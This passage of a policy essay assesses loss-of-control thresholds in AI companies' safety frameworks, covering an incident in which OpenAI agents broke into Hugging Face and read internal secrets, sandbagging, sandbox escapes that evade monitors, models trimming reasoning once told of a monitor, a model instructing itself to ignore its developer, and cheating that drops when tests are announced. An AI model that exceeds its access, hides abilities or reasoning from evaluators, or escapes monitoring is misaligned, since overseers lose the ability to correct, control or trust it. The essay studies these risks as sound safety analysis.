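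Staff also had no firm rule for when to stop. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents using a message board to move around the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. The agents later gained access that few outside users could get, reading 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

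Companies have a financial reason to leave such gaps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of that used by the work it monitors. A company under pressure to train its next model quickly may not devote that much computing power to monitoring internal work unless its own rules or the law require it.

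The law closes only part of the gap. California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice both cover internal use, but the Code does so only for models within its scope. Constantin notes that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the research model that did most of the hacking.

A company could limit its thresholds to misuse but apply them earlier. That would help, since tighter security during training restricts a misaligned model as well as a thief. But the company would still be choosing protections with human attackers in mind, so it might secure the model's weights and vet its staff without checking what the model did with the access it already had.

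### Tests that a model can defeat

A company that cares only about misuse still has to trust its tests. Suppose 20% of new models have some dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and the tests miss it 10% of the time. Then 2% of new models pass when they should have failed.

Now suppose that 30% of the models with the capability successfully hide it from the testers. These make up 6% of all models, and all of them pass. Among the other 14% of models that have the capability, the tests miss it a tenth of the time, which adds 1.4 percentage points. The share of all models that wrongly pass rises from 2% to 7.4%.

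Repeating the tests would not help much if models hide their abilities. If the company ran a second test whose ordinary errors were independent of the first test's, and failed any model that either test flagged, the share of wrong passes without hiding would drop from 2% to 0.2%. With hiding, it would drop only from 7.4% to 6.14%, because a model that hides its ability in one test can hide it in the next. Even a test with no ordinary errors would let 6% through.

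The example is invented, and it is probably pessimistic because it assumes that hiding always works. If testers caught half of the models that tried to hide a capability, wrong passes would fall to 4.4%. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often a real model would hide a dangerous capability, but the experiments in which models scored lower under threat of restrictions suggest that it happens in at least some settings.

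One reply is that sandbagging, meaning deliberately poor performance on a test, is a problem with tests, which a company can fix without setting a threshold for loss of control. OpenAI took roughly that approach in 2025, when it listed sandbagging among the capabilities that needed further research. If a model sandbagged, OpenAI would look for a test that overcame the problem or else assume a cautious upper bound on the model's capabilities.

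This is a good reply for deception alone. The example shows that a misuse framework needs a way to deal with evaluation deception. That could be a separate threshold, as Raman and colleagues propose, or a rule about how to test. The example doesn't show that the framework needs a threshold for self-replication or for resisting shutdown. An upper bound with a generous allowance for hidden ability will also make some harmless models fail.

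Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the extra requirements for a model that could act autonomously for long periods, or that undermined its safeguards, applied only if the model had already reached High or Critical in one of the three main areas. A model that hid its skill at hacking could be rated below High, and then those requirements would not apply either. A company can avoid this by having at least one trigger for deception or autonomy that doesn't depend on its misuse test results.

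### Listing a risk does not limit it

Adding loss of control to a framework may change very little. The best evidence is a December 2025 study in which Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard, and vague promises scored lower than firm ones. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

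Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for measures against loss of control was only 6%. OpenAI scored highest on these, at 30%, and nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Stelling and colleagues call these measures "vastly underdeveloped" and found that companies tended to describe research they hoped to do. Safeguards against misuse also scored low, from 10% to 40%, but even the lowest score was above the median for loss of control.

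Google DeepMind is the clearest example of a company that lists loss of control as a risk but sets no firm limit on it. Its framework included thresholds for misalignment but described them as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and it set no criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI described what its safeguards should achieve, such as making a model unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but gave no measurable standard for judging whether they did.

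The scores need some caution because they measure what companies promised in writing, and a company's practice could be better or worse. Some low-scoring companies left loss of control out on purpose. Cohere, for instance, excluded autonomy and self-replication because it considered research on them methodologically immature. The median of 6% therefore mixes companies that listed the risk and did little about it with companies that never listed it. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third overall. Several companies have since changed their frameworks, including Anthropic, which in February 2026 replaced the version in the study.

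Even so, the study is strong evidence against judging a framework by its list of risks. It is a weaker reason to leave loss of control off the list, because misuse thresholds have much the same faults, and few people would drop biological weapons from a framework over them. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds, and none gave a measurable target for misuse safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which users can get past them.

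Weak mitigations make a loss-of-control threshold harder for a company to accept. A company without adequate mitigations would have to stop when it reached a clear threshold, so it has an incentive to set the threshold very high or to word it so loosely that it limits nothing.

### OpenAI's cyber threshold in August 2026

Defenders of a narrow scope can also argue that models posing a loss-of-control risk will trigger misuse thresholds anyway. A model that could escape its developer's control would probably be good at hacking, so a threshold for cyberattacks should bring it under stricter rules. OpenAI's actions in August 2026 are a partial test of this argument.

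On 7 August, less than three weeks after connecting the Hugging Face break-in to its own tests, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

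OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. It also began to monitor Astra for misaligned behaviour wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training. On 18 August, OpenAI cited both the possible Critical rating and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating. OpenAI then said it had to guard against harmful actions by the model itself as well as against malicious users, and that the model's own actions posed a risk during internal development too.

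So a threshold in a category usually associated with misuse led, before release, to measures against loss of control. But OpenAI's threshold already covered more than misuse. It included what a model could do without human help, and the 2025 framework listed OpenAI's own infrastructure as a possible target. A company whose threshold covered only how much a model helps a human hacker would have had much less reason to monitor the model during training.

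OpenAI's Critical threshold did not restrict the models that caused the incident. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved in the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved, had only reached High, and the research model behind most of the activity was of comparable scale. The break-in itself prompted OpenAI's first response, which was to immediately pause research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access.

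The new monitoring rules show the same limitation. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That requirement would have applied to Sol in July, and very probably to the research model, but it takes effect below the Critical cyber threshold. The Critical finding added monitoring of every other use of Astra with tools.

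A cyber threshold also measures skill, and skill did not predict which model would misbehave. After the July incident, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking test and surrounded them with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack those instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests. Astra, the better hacker, never tried. The comparison is limited because OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to respect such restrictions and the decoys tested only one kind of misbehavior. But ranking the models by cyber capability would have made Astra the greater concern, even though Sol was more likely to repeat the incident, judging by this test.

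OpenAI's response was also milder than its rules seemed to require. The 2025 framework called for halting development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of the new controls. The company could reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating on 7 August, and that by 1 September it considered its safeguards sufficient. Still, outsiders would find it hard to say when the halt should have begun or ended.

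Some routes to loss of control involve no hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that misalignment had driven it and that cyber incidents are only one possible result of misalignment. In one of the cases OpenAI disclosed in September, a model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer, which did not require breaking into anything. A model also would not need to break in if it tampered with its successor's training using access its developer had given it. OpenAI's self-improvement threshold might apply to a model capable of such sabotage, but a cyber threshold might not.

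A loss-of-control threshold would not necessarily have stopped the agents in July either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company that makes that mistake will also place the model below a capability threshold for loss of control. A threshold that also counted observed behaviour, such as unauthorised internet access, would have been less vulnerable to this error, because an OpenAI team had already seen agents getting online in late May.

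## How can a loss-of-control threshold be written and measured?

Raman and colleagues offer a good standard for any threshold: several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed it. The wording of most existing loss-of-control thresholds fails this standard. Companies and researchers have tried to set limits on automated AI research, self-replication, evaluation deception and dishonesty. The evidence is best for automated AI research, and even there, well-informed people disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

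### Automated AI research

Under Raman and colleagues' proposal, a model poses an intolerable risk if it carries out open-ended machine-learning tasks that would contribute to critical steps in improving a model, or if it "substantially accelerates" research in AI, robotics or another sensitive field. They acknowledge in a footnote that a model could do the machine-learning tasks but lack the resources to keep improving itself.

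This threshold depends mostly on the word "substantially", and elsewhere the paper defines "substantial" only as greater than detectable. Raman and colleagues also give a template for a more precise version, in which AI speeds up machine-learning development by y% and makes loss of control z% more likely. A company can choose a value for y, but to fill in z it would need a kind of probability estimate that nobody knows how to make.

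Companies have since chosen different values for y. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set one version of its Critical level at a fivefold speed-up, meaning a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 uses a twofold speed-up. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must be plausibly due to AI automating the work rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

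METR spent 11 weeks examining whether this was happening and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, which is the threshold. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

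METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If total progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier rate. That would meet Anthropic's second condition only if the condition requires AI to account for most of the doubling rather than all of it.

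Anthropic has been close to the threshold since at least the summer. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. Anthropic later wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

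Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR concluded in its formal review only that this was "plausible". When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it did not treat the threshold as crossed. Mowshowitz (2026) objects to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's safety documentation.

All of these positions fit the evidence, because some estimates are above two and others below it, and Anthropic's wording doesn't specify who has to prove what. Raman and colleagues suggest two ways to compare an uncertain measurement with a limit. A developer can check whether the average is below the limit or, more cautiously, whether the upper end of the plausible range is. Anthropic is roughly at the limit by the first rule and well past it by the second. A threshold that named one of these rules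 in advance would have produced an answer, and the cautious rule seems right for a threshold meant as an early warning.

The threshold also depends on whether it refers to multiplying a company's overall progress or the work of its researchers. Cotra argues that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' work. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. Better methods require both labour and experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. The range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes 4 to 9, and Cotra raises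 it to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times in their own work, which is surprisingly close to the estimate from a very simple model. The model's figures are rough, but they show that the same company could truthfully report either a twofold or a tenfold acceleration in the same month, and "substantially accelerates research" could refer to either.

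Outsiders also can't check the result. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Published accounts also describe the comparison period differently. AP (2026) compares Anthropic's pace with its pace a year ago, Cotra with the twelve months before October 2025, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, with March 2024 to October 2025. The ratio will come out too low if AI was already helping a good deal during part of the baseline period.

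In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic then updated the threshold before its next report, according to its August report. The company may have had good reasons for the change, but it makes its ratings harder to compare over time.

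### Self-replication

Self-replication looks easier to test, because a copy of a model is either running or not. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two models software for operating a computer and told each to copy itself. Meta's Llama model produced a separate running copy in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen model did so in 90%.

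The trials showed that models could carry out one step of self-replication when told to and without obstacles, which is far from an escape. Both models had openly available weights and ran on the researchers' own computers, so they did not have to steal their weights from a protected server, pay for computing power or survive attempts to remove them.

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, splits self-replication into stages: obtaining a model's weights, getting money and computing power, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to 9 groups. The model struggled to pass identity checks at cloud companies and to set up copies that would last.

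Allowing ten attempts raises such a score considerably. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, a model needs only a 7% chance per attempt to succeed at least once in ten about half the time. Counting any success in ten is reasonable if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but not if the first failure would raise an alarm. Scores on separate stages also overstate the chance of completing the whole sequence. A model that completed each of four stages 80% of the time would complete all four only 41% of the time if the stages were independent.

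Success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on the institute's research on more than 30 advanced systems, found no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not copy their weights out of OpenAI either.

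AISI's latest tests cover an earlier stage, in which a model escapes its sandbox. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an experiment in which researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the version with the weakest protections, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

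The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If refusals count as failures, the model escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. A threshold for capability should use the higher figure, because a differently trained version of the model might not refuse. A threshold for what the model tends to do should count the refusals. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither figure describes the public product.

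A developer that waits for a model to complete the whole sequence will act too late. Raman and colleagues say that self-replication can be a red line, but that the threshold "must be set several levels prior to this point". They give general reasons for such a margin: tests may miss some of what a model can do, and people can get round nearly all safeguards or remove them with further training. Self-replication adds another reason, because the developer may no longer be able to withdraw the model once copies are running elsewhere.

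The same paper doesn't follow this advice. Its table of recommended thresholds lists a model being "capable of self-replication or self-exfiltration" (copying its own weights out of the developer's systems), so a company could cite the paper for either version. The table should set an earlier threshold, perhaps when a model can complete most of the stages separately, even if it has never completed them all in one run.

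A small number of trials can't show that a model is safely below such a threshold. If a model in the Fudan study had failed all ten trials, its true success rate could still have been as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate was below 1%, a tester would need about 300 failures in a row. Running that many trials is practical for a simple computer task, but much less so for one that takes an agent several days.

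### Evaluation deception

Raman and colleagues' threshold for deception is entirely qualitative. A model poses an intolerable risk if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety. Raman and colleagues are very confident that developers should not let a model cross this threshold, but they admit that somebody would have to quantify it first.

Raman and colleagues review several methods for the obvious approach, which is to test whether a model deceives people, and they don't think any of them is mature enough to rely on when a lot is at stake. The methods include checking a model's answers for consistency, reading a "scratchpad" in which it reasons before answering, and comparing its internal representation of a sentence with what it writes. Raman and colleagues warn in particular that more powerful models might detect that someone was reading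 the scratchpad and leave out reasoning that would reveal deception.

The tests of 2026 seem to support that warning. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. Models also need to write down less. Without showing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas no earlier model that AISI tested had got beyond about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

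Since testers can't reliably detect deception, Raman and colleagues propose measuring evaluation awareness, which deception requires. Under their provisional limit, in which they have less confidence, a model poses an intolerable risk if it can tell evaluation from deployment at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned. A model with no awareness would be right 50% of the time by guessing. At 60%, they argue, the model has some real ability to underperform on purpose, and the developer should stop scaling it up.

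To see what this limit requires, suppose a tester shows a model equal numbers of tests and real uses. The model correctly recognises a share *h* of the tests. It also mistakes a share *f* of the real uses for tests, so it gets 1 − *f* of those right. Its overall accuracy is the average of the two:

accuracy = (*h* + 1 − *f*) / 2

In one of AISI's pre-release tests, according to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. If that counts as recognising the test, then *h* is 0.96, and the result depends on *f*:

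| Share of real uses taken for tests (*f*) | Overall accuracy | Past the 60% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | Yes |
| 50% | 73% | Yes |
| 76% | 60% | Just |
| 96% | 50% | No |

The model crosses the limit only if it mistakes at most 76% of real uses for tests. 凤凰网 gives no figure for real use, so we can't tell from the 96% whether Mythos 5.2 has crossed. If a model wondered whether it was being tested in 96% of real conversations too, it would do no better than chance at telling them from tests. The figure may also overstate *h*, because a model that considers whether it is in a test hasn't necessarily concluded that it is. It seems quite likely that Mythos 5.2 is past the 60% limit, since it would otherwise have to mistake more than 76% of real uses for tests. But that is a guess, which a developer could check by running the same measurement on ordinary conversations.

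Anthropic has a different measure. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, on transcripts of its automated audits. The tools linked an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of the Opus 5.5 transcripts. This measure is stricter than AISI's because it counts awareness only when it affects a choice. Like AISI's, it supplies a possible *h* but no *f*, because it covers only audits.

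The 60% limit also makes sense only with an even mix of tests and real uses, or with a score that weights the two equally. If only 1% of the cases were tests, a model that labelled everything as real use would be right 99% of the time without any awareness of being tested.

The number of questions in each test also matters, because Raman and colleagues want developers to repeat the measurement often during training. A model that guesses on 100 questions has about a 3% chance of getting 60 or more right. Over 50 such tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 76%. Using 1,000 questions per test would nearly eliminate these false alarms with little extra effort.

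Raman and colleagues themselves point out a flaw that adding more questions can't fix. A model might recognise tests perfectly well but answer at random when asked, and so keep scoring 50% however capable it became. The 60% limit works only if the model answers honestly at least until it reaches that level, which a threshold for deception shouldn't have to assume.

A tester can compare what a model does under different conditions instead of asking it questions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line telling it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple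 of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

The difference between two such rates would make a better threshold than the 60% proxy, because it measures how far test results misrepresent the model's behaviour elsewhere. But Fable 5.1 had the smaller difference and cheated far more often, so a company would need limits on both the difference and the behaviour itself. The difference could also miss a model that recognised tests without being told and behaved well in both conditions. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

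### Honesty scores

In August 2025, xAI published a framework with one of the few numerical limits companies have set for loss of control. Under the framework, xAI would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark was below 50%. The limit applied to a test score and did not specify how much harm would be tolerable.

MASK, a benchmark from researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, separates lying from being wrong. Testers first ask a model a question neutrally to find its normal answer. They then ask again under pressure, for example after instructing the model to act as a company's publicist and protect the company's reputation. If the model contradicts its earlier answer, that counts as a lie. If it gives the same wrong answer both times, that counts as a sincere mistake and is not penalised.

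xAI's limit does much better on Raman and colleagues' standard than the word "substantially" does, because two evaluators with the same model and questions should get nearly the same score. But it limits only how often a model contradicts itself on one set of questions, most of which involve somebody pushing it to lie. It doesn't cover how serious the lies are, whether the model would mislead its testers without being pushed, or whether people could shut it down.

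One half is also a very loose limit. A model that lied on 49% of the questions would pass, and xAI's own documentation reports rates of 43% for Grok 4 and up to 49% for Grok 4.1. If a model lied at a 49% rate in independent situations of the same kind, it would have about a 97% chance of lying at least once in five. A lower limit would still be a limit on the wrong thing. A model could be honest on MASK and still resist changes to its goals, and a dishonest chatbot with no access to other systems might not threaten anyone's control. The score would be more useful as one of several warning signs.

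### How a biological threshold compares

Raman and colleagues' biological threshold is more specific than any of their proposals for autonomy or deception. A model crosses the threshold if it raises an attacker's chance of success at any stage of an attack by at least 25 percentage points. The limit is also 25 points when testers use another measure, such as the accuracy of an attack plan. A model also crosses the threshold if it moves a non-expert halfway to expert level and the gain is at least 10 points.

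Because the limit applies to uplift, experts test it by scoring attack plans that volunteers write with and without the model. They may disagree about how to score a plan, but the plans written without the model give them a clear baseline.

One weakness of this test is that the plans are fictional, so the scores depend on experts' judgement of what would work. A study also needs about 55 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 50%. Raman and colleagues call the 25-point figure provisional and say it roughly matches a warning line that Anthropic already used. Nobody derived it from a tolerable number of deaths, so it is as much a matter of judgement as Anthropic's factor of two. The test could also fail if a model hides its abilities.

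The main advantage of the biological threshold is its comparison group, and a test for loss of control can have one too. peralice compared a model's behavior with and without a sentence about being tested, which is the same design with the model in place of the volunteers. METR compared Anthropic's progress with Anthropic's own earlier progress, which is a weaker comparison because much else changed in the meantime. The self-replication tests need no comparison because a model left on a hard drive does not copy itself. MASK compares answers to neutral questions with answers given under pressure, but xAI's limit uses it to measure lying under pressure, which is only loosely connected to control.

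Meta's 2026 framework, by contrast, describes outcomes in which control fails. These outcomes are closer to what people care about, but testers still have to work out which test results would show that a model could cause them.

### One score for thirteen models

Each of these limits covers only part of the problem. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the parts in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. Borrowing from theories of crime, they assume that loss of control requires a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring. They divide these into 13 aspects, including power-seeking, cyber capability and deception, and measure them with 29 tests. They then multiply the scores for motive, capability and evasion to get a single loss-of-control score.

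Multiplication captures the idea, familiar from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that all the conditions have to be present together. A model that scored 0.9 for motive, 0.9 for capability and 0.1 for evasion would get 0.08 overall, less than the 0.13 of a model that scored 0.5 on each. (These scores are invented.)

Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts anything by running 13 models through 400 simulated cases in which an agent had a harmful objective and a monitor to evade. The cases covered models that modify themselves beyond what people authorised, undermine rival agents, pursue hidden goals or cooperate to get round restrictions. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved its objective and the monitor, an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, did not detect it.

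The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the score accounted for about 70% of the variation between models. Capability alone could not explain the result, since Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than the similarly capable GPT-5.2. When Huang and colleagues matched scores to individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, or only about a third of the variation. The score is therefore a better guide to which models fail more often overall than to what any one model will do in a particular situation.

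This is the most promising attempt so far at an overall measure, but it is not ready to serve as a threshold. The correlation of 0.84 is based on only 13 models, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95. Huang and colleagues also built each scenario from the same aspects that the score measures, so some correlation was to be expected. The failure rate depends on the monitor as much as on the model, and a better monitor than GPT-4.1 would have lowered it. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind those companies are testing now.

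Multiplication also makes the score sensitive to the test that is easiest to fool. Suppose the first model in the invented example was hiding its skill at evasion, and its true evasion score was 0.4 instead of 0.1. Its overall score would rise from 0.08 to 0.32, and the model that had looked safer would be much more dangerous than the other. Tests are worst at measuring evasion, for the same reasons that undermine the 60% proxy.

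A regulator would still have to decide which score was too high. It could choose an acceptable failure rate in a fixed set of scenarios, then use simulations like Huang and colleagues' to find the corresponding score. That would open the choice to criticism, but it would remain uncertain whether simulated failures resemble real ones. Until someone repeats the study with current models and scenarios designed by other people, the score is better suited to comparing models and finding weaknesses than to deciding when to stop.

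### What happens when a model crosses a line

Raman and colleagues intend some of their thresholds to be strict. They say that development should stop when a model passes the 60% limit and that developers should never permit persistent deception of evaluators. They allow that other thresholds might trigger only stronger risk management. They also cite a survey in which almost 97% of AI experts thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model crosses a threshold.

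The clearest case of a threshold restricting a company's work is still OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to slow down and monitor its Astra model, which followed from a cyber threshold and a real break-in. Thresholds for loss of control have not restricted companies as clearly. The title of the Fudan paper declared that models had passed a red line, but Meta and Alibaba both went on to release more capable models. A MASK score of 49% meets xAI's condition for release. Anthropic's twofold limit has led to a warning to investors, an outside review and a public argument, but the company released a more capable model without declaring the limit crossed.

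This is partly because these thresholds are vague. Anthropic measures its own acceleration, chooses the baseline, and decides how much of the change is due to AI and whether it has reached a factor of two. When estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, the company can honestly describe the threshold as imminent for a long time. For the threshold to constrain the company, it would have to commit beforehand to a baseline, a method and a rule for uncertain results, and let someone else apply them.

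## Why did Meta leave loss of control out in 2025 and add it in 2026?

Meta's framework of February 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the version of April 2026 added loss of control. Meta barely changed its tests for deciding which risks belong in the framework, but it did change the kind of outcome it set out to prevent. For loss of control, it now asks whether a model could defeat the controls the company relies on today, instead of trying to predict a catastrophe.

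### The 2025 framework

Meta (2025) wrote its *Frontier AI Framework* to meet its Seoul commitments. It first listed six catastrophic outcomes to prevent, then worked out scenarios that could bring them about and tested whether a model would make those scenarios possible. Three of the outcomes were automated break-ins at well-protected companies, automated attacks on unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud on a scale that does widespread economic damage. The other three involved helping people of various skill levels obtain or develop chemical or biological weapons.

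Meta stopped there to prioritize what it called the most urgent outcomes. It did not want to spread its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks" from capabilities that its models might never plausibly have. This is the objection from speculation, although Meta applied it to theoretical risks in general and made no specific argument about loss of control.

Meta's method also made loss of control hard to include. Meta defined a threat scenario as a description of how some actor might use a model to cause a catastrophe, which doesn't cover a model that works against its own developer without anyone using it to do so. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta did mention two of the usual precursors to loss of control. It said that deception could make test results unreliable and that automated AI research could increase a model's capabilities, but it treated both as measurement problems and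 set no limit on either.

Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a critique published three days later, called it strange to cover only misuse when experts expected AI agents to be a major trend that year. The criticism was mostly fair. Meta's cyber scenarios did include fully automated attacks, but only ones that somebody wanted to happen.

The Center also objected to the wording of the highest threshold, which a model reached only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and asked whether a model would count if another could do the same thing. Meta's glossary suggests it would not, because the scenario had to be one that would not occur without that model. Two equally dangerous models from rival companies could therefore each stay below the threshold because the other existed. The Center also complained that a model could escape mitigation if it helped with only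 one important step of an attack. This objection is weaker, because Meta's second level covered significant uplift short of enabling a whole scenario.

### Nearly the same four tests

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version, dated 7 April 2026 in its change log. A risk has to pass four tests to be included:

- **Plausible.** Meta can identify a causal pathway to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
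- **Catastrophic.** The harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, or at that cost, with existing tools.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the effects at once, or would have no feasible way to prevent them.

The tests resemble the Frontier Model Forum's, and three of them are the same as in 2025. Meta changed the third test by excluding general-purpose AI from the existing tools, so a danger that today's models already pose can still count as new. This change matters for misuse but doesn't explain why Meta added loss of control, which would have passed either version of the test because it can't happen without an AI system.

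The first test was more likely the obstacle in 2025, because it required a pathway that Meta could simulate, and researchers disagree about how a loss of control would unfold.

### Defining the outcome as a failed control

Version 2 avoids this disagreement by not trying to list the catastrophes that might follow from loss of control. It defines loss of control as people being unable to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems with potentially significant effects, with no feasible way to regain that ability. Meta's own research and threat modelling had found that many routes to loss of control involve the failure of the same few controls. Meta therefore made the failure of two of them the outcome to prevent. These are the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment and the ability to monitor the model in operation.

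For each control, Meta describes two ways a model could defeat it. It then tests for the necessary abilities in two stages, starting with fairly simple tasks called capability checkpoints. A model that meets at least one checkpoint goes on to harder tests; otherwise it gets the lowest risk rating.

| Control | How it could fail | Checkpoint | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging safety before deployment | AI research moves faster than Meta can test the results | Consistently completes software tasks that take a professional two hours or more | Does the research of a senior engineer at Meta, or AI progress speeds up substantially |
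| Judging safety before deployment | Test results stop predicting behaviour in use | Performs very differently on target tests than on control tests, when the evaluation is designed to elicit this | Recognises tests and adapts to them with high consistency, undetected |
| Monitoring in operation | The model disables its monitors, or changes its behaviour to evade them | Carries out a main task and a conflicting side task together with little loss of performance | Does both while bypassing the monitors, undetected |

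The results feed into three risk levels, which apply to misuse as well. Meta changed what triggers them and also what they require:

| Level | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk: stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk: develop only with adequate safeguards |
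| High | The model gives significant uplift: do not release, and reduce the risk to moderate | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate (2026: "moderate or lower") | No significant uplift: release | No substantial contribution: deploy |

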